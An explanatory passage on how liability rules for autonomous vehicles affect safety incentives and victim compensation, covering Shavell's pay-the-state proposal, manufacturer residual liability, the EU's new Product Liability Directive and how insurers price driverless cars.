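Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, claims that ordinary strict liability would make driverless cars no safer than having no liability at all. Suppose two such cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. Without liability, each bears their own loss. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, so each still loses $25,000. The crash costs $50,000 in total, but each owner considers only half of that when buying a car or deciding how far to travel.

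In Shavell's model, each owner chooses how many miles to travel and how much to spend on safety so as to maximise

`b(y) − x − k · y · ŷ · q(x, x̂) · h`

Here *y* is the owner's mileage, *b*(*y*) is what the travel is worth to them, and *x* is their spending on safety. The other owners' mileage and spending are *ŷ* and *x̂*. The constant *k* determines how often cars meet, *q* is the chance that a meeting ends in a crash, and *h* is the loss to each car. Each crash causes society a loss of 2*h*, but owners count only *h*, so they spend too little on safety and travel too far, given what everyone else does.

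Making manufacturers pay instead of owners does not help, because manufacturers recover the money from their customers through a charge per mile. Shavell proposes that each side pay its damages to the state. An owner then bears their own $25,000 loss and the cost of a $25,000 payment, for a total of $50,000. The published version, Shavell (2020), reaches the same conclusion.

Victims would get nothing from the other side and would have to rely on their own insurance. Shavell considers this cheaper than compensation through the courts. But a cyclist with poor insurance would be much worse off. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) adds that victims who receive no damages have no reason to sue, so the state could no longer rely on them to enforce the rules.

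The two sides would also benefit from hiding a crash, which would save them a combined $50,000 in the example. Shavell expects electronic records to prevent this if the state requires companies to report what the records contain. Cruise, however, had the recording of its crash and still sent regulators incomplete reports.

His argument is also weakest for the people who most need protection, because it depends on both sides suffering a loss. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, nearly all the harm falls on the pedestrian, so a company that compensates the pedestrian in full already bears nearly the whole cost. Paying the state instead would add little to the company's incentive and leave the victim uncompensated. The problem also disappears if both cars belong to one company, which then has to pay for the injuries in both.

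### Leaving the remaining losses with the manufacturer

Guerra and colleagues propose *manufacturer residual liability* for machines that a person operates or supervises. An operator whose negligence causes the harm pays for it, and a negligent victim bears the loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if the machine had no defect.

Because the manufacturer pays for accidents that careful people did not prevent, it chooses its spending on safety research, *r*, to minimise

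`r + (w · z / r) · p · L`

The operator's use of the machine is *w*, the victim's activity is *z*, *p* reflects how likely an accident is when both are careful, and *L* is the loss. Suppose that *w* · *z* · *p* · *L* is 4, with money measured in millions of dollars. If the manufacturer spends $1 million on research, it faces $4 million of expected liability, for a total of $5 million. Spending $2 million leaves $2 million of liability, for a total of $4 million. Spending $4 million leaves $1 million, for a total of $5 million again. The manufacturer therefore spends $2 million, which is also best for society. It can charge operators by use to discourage overuse.

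The rule has two serious limits. It excludes fully driverless machines, such as Waymo's cars. It also assumes that operators will take proper care to avoid having to pay, but people who supervise reliable software often become inattentive, and many could not pay for a death. In the Key Largo crash, McGee was negligent, so under this rule Tesla might have paid nothing unless the victims could prove a malfunction. A manufacturer that expects drivers to lose concentration would then have little reason to design a system that keeps them alert, and the law could make the driver a moral crumple zone.

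The rules differ most in what they offer an injured person. Suppose a car hits a cyclist who was riding carefully:

| Rule | Software ran a red light | Software drove faultlessly | A person drove faultlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US law | Manufacturer pays if the cyclist proves a defect or negligence | Usually nobody | Nobody |
| Abbott; Widen and Koopman | Manufacturer pays | Nobody | Nobody |
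| Abraham and Rabin | Manufacturers' fund pays | Manufacturers' fund pays | Nobody |
| Shavell | Company pays the state | Company pays the state | Driver pays the state, if the rule covers all cars |
| Guerra and colleagues | Manufacturer pays if a person was supervising carefully | Same | Outside the rule |

"Nobody" here means the cyclist must rely on their own insurance or savings. Abbott's entry assumes the manufacturer has shown that its software is safer than people.

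### When the liability rule chooses the performer

A company can prefer people or software for purely legal reasons. Suppose it needs 10 million miles of deliveries, and wages and software cost the same before damages. Human drivers would cause ten crashes and software six, each doing $100,000 of harm. Victims could prove negligence in seven of the human drivers' crashes. If the company employs the drivers, it pays $700,000 in damages. If the software's maker is strictly liable for every crash, the maker owes $600,000 and passes that on to the company in a higher price. The company picks the software, which is also safer.

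If the drivers are contractors and the company is not liable for their crashes, it pays nothing for the harm and picks them, even though they cause four more crashes. The contractors might demand more pay for taking on the risk, but not much more if they have few assets to lose.

The bias can also favour software. Suppose a program that drives worse than employees causes 15 crashes, but victims can afford to prove a design defect in only three. The company then pays $300,000 in damages if it uses the software and $700,000 if it uses employees, so it picks the software even though it is more dangerous. Abbott assumes that the law favours people because strict liability is easier to establish than negligence. That is true for a broken alarm, but liability for a disputed driving decision can be harder to prove against software than against a person.

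To avoid both kinds of bias, the law would have to charge people and machines the same share of the harm they cause. Judging both by the same standard of driving comes close, and so would strict liability for both. German law already makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, liable for injuries from its operation without proof of carelessness, whether a person or a machine is driving. Abraham and Rabin's fund would instead mean strict responsibility for automated cars and negligence for most ordinary ones.

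The best rule may also change over time. *Tort Law for Robots* (Guerra and Pi, 2024) favours a specially designed negligence standard while people and machines still share the market. During that period, the rule has to encourage customers to adopt safer machines and manufacturers to improve them.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union still bases liability on a defect but has made defects easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, which each member state must write into national law, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not fault.

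The directive explicitly treats software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer remains liable for flaws introduced by updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. These rules suit driving software, which may change many times after the car enters service.

Because the company has the evidence, the rule also lets a court order it to disclose what it knows if the victim has presented a plausible case. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the claim is likely true. The company can still try to disprove what the court presumes.

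Suppose a driverless car in Munich drags a pedestrian after a collision, as the Cruise car did. The victim could show what happened and ask the court to order the company to hand over the recording and the software's logs, instead of having to work out from the outside why the car moved. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves.

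A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. The directive also does not say how safe driving software must be, so courts will have to decide whether a car that is safer than human drivers on average can still be defective because it handled one situation badly.

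### How insurers price driverless cars

Insurers have to price this liability. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is on. A customer can therefore pay two rates on the same trip, depending on whether software or a person drove each mile.

The discount does not prove that the software halves the risk, because drivers may switch it on mostly on easier roads, and Lemonade may be using a low price to attract customers. Where the owner still has to supervise, the price also reflects the combined performance of the person and the software.

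Waymo's crash figures suggest that the difference could be much larger for a fleet without drivers. Suppose each crash with an injury cost $100,000 and an insurer had to pay for all of them. The insurer would need about 38 cents a mile for human drivers, who have 3.77 such crashes per million miles, and about 7 cents for Waymo, which has 0.67. It would have to charge more to cover its expenses and keep a reserve in case one flaw affects the whole fleet.

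Allianz Partners will provide Waymo with fleet and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich, according to PYMNTS. Buying both from one insurer could spare victims a dispute over whether poor maintenance or faulty software caused a crash. A 2018 British act already protects victims from some of this by requiring the insurer of a car that causes a crash while driving itself to pay the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

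PYMNTS counts 38 American states with rules on liability cover for driverless cars. The required minimum is lowest in Arkansas, at $750,000, and highest in California, at $5 million. A ride-hailing driver in California needs only $1 million of cover while carrying a passenger. California's higher minimum for driverless cars makes them somewhat more expensive to run, but it also makes more money available to victims. If $5 million had to cover a whole fleet, though, five crashes like those in the model would use it up.

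Some insurers now also cover the cost of replacing machines with people. In a policy announced for November 2026, the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido pays for injuries caused by a customer's AI robot. It also pays the wages of workers who replace the robot, or the cost of renting another one. The premium is about 20% higher than for conventional industrial cover.
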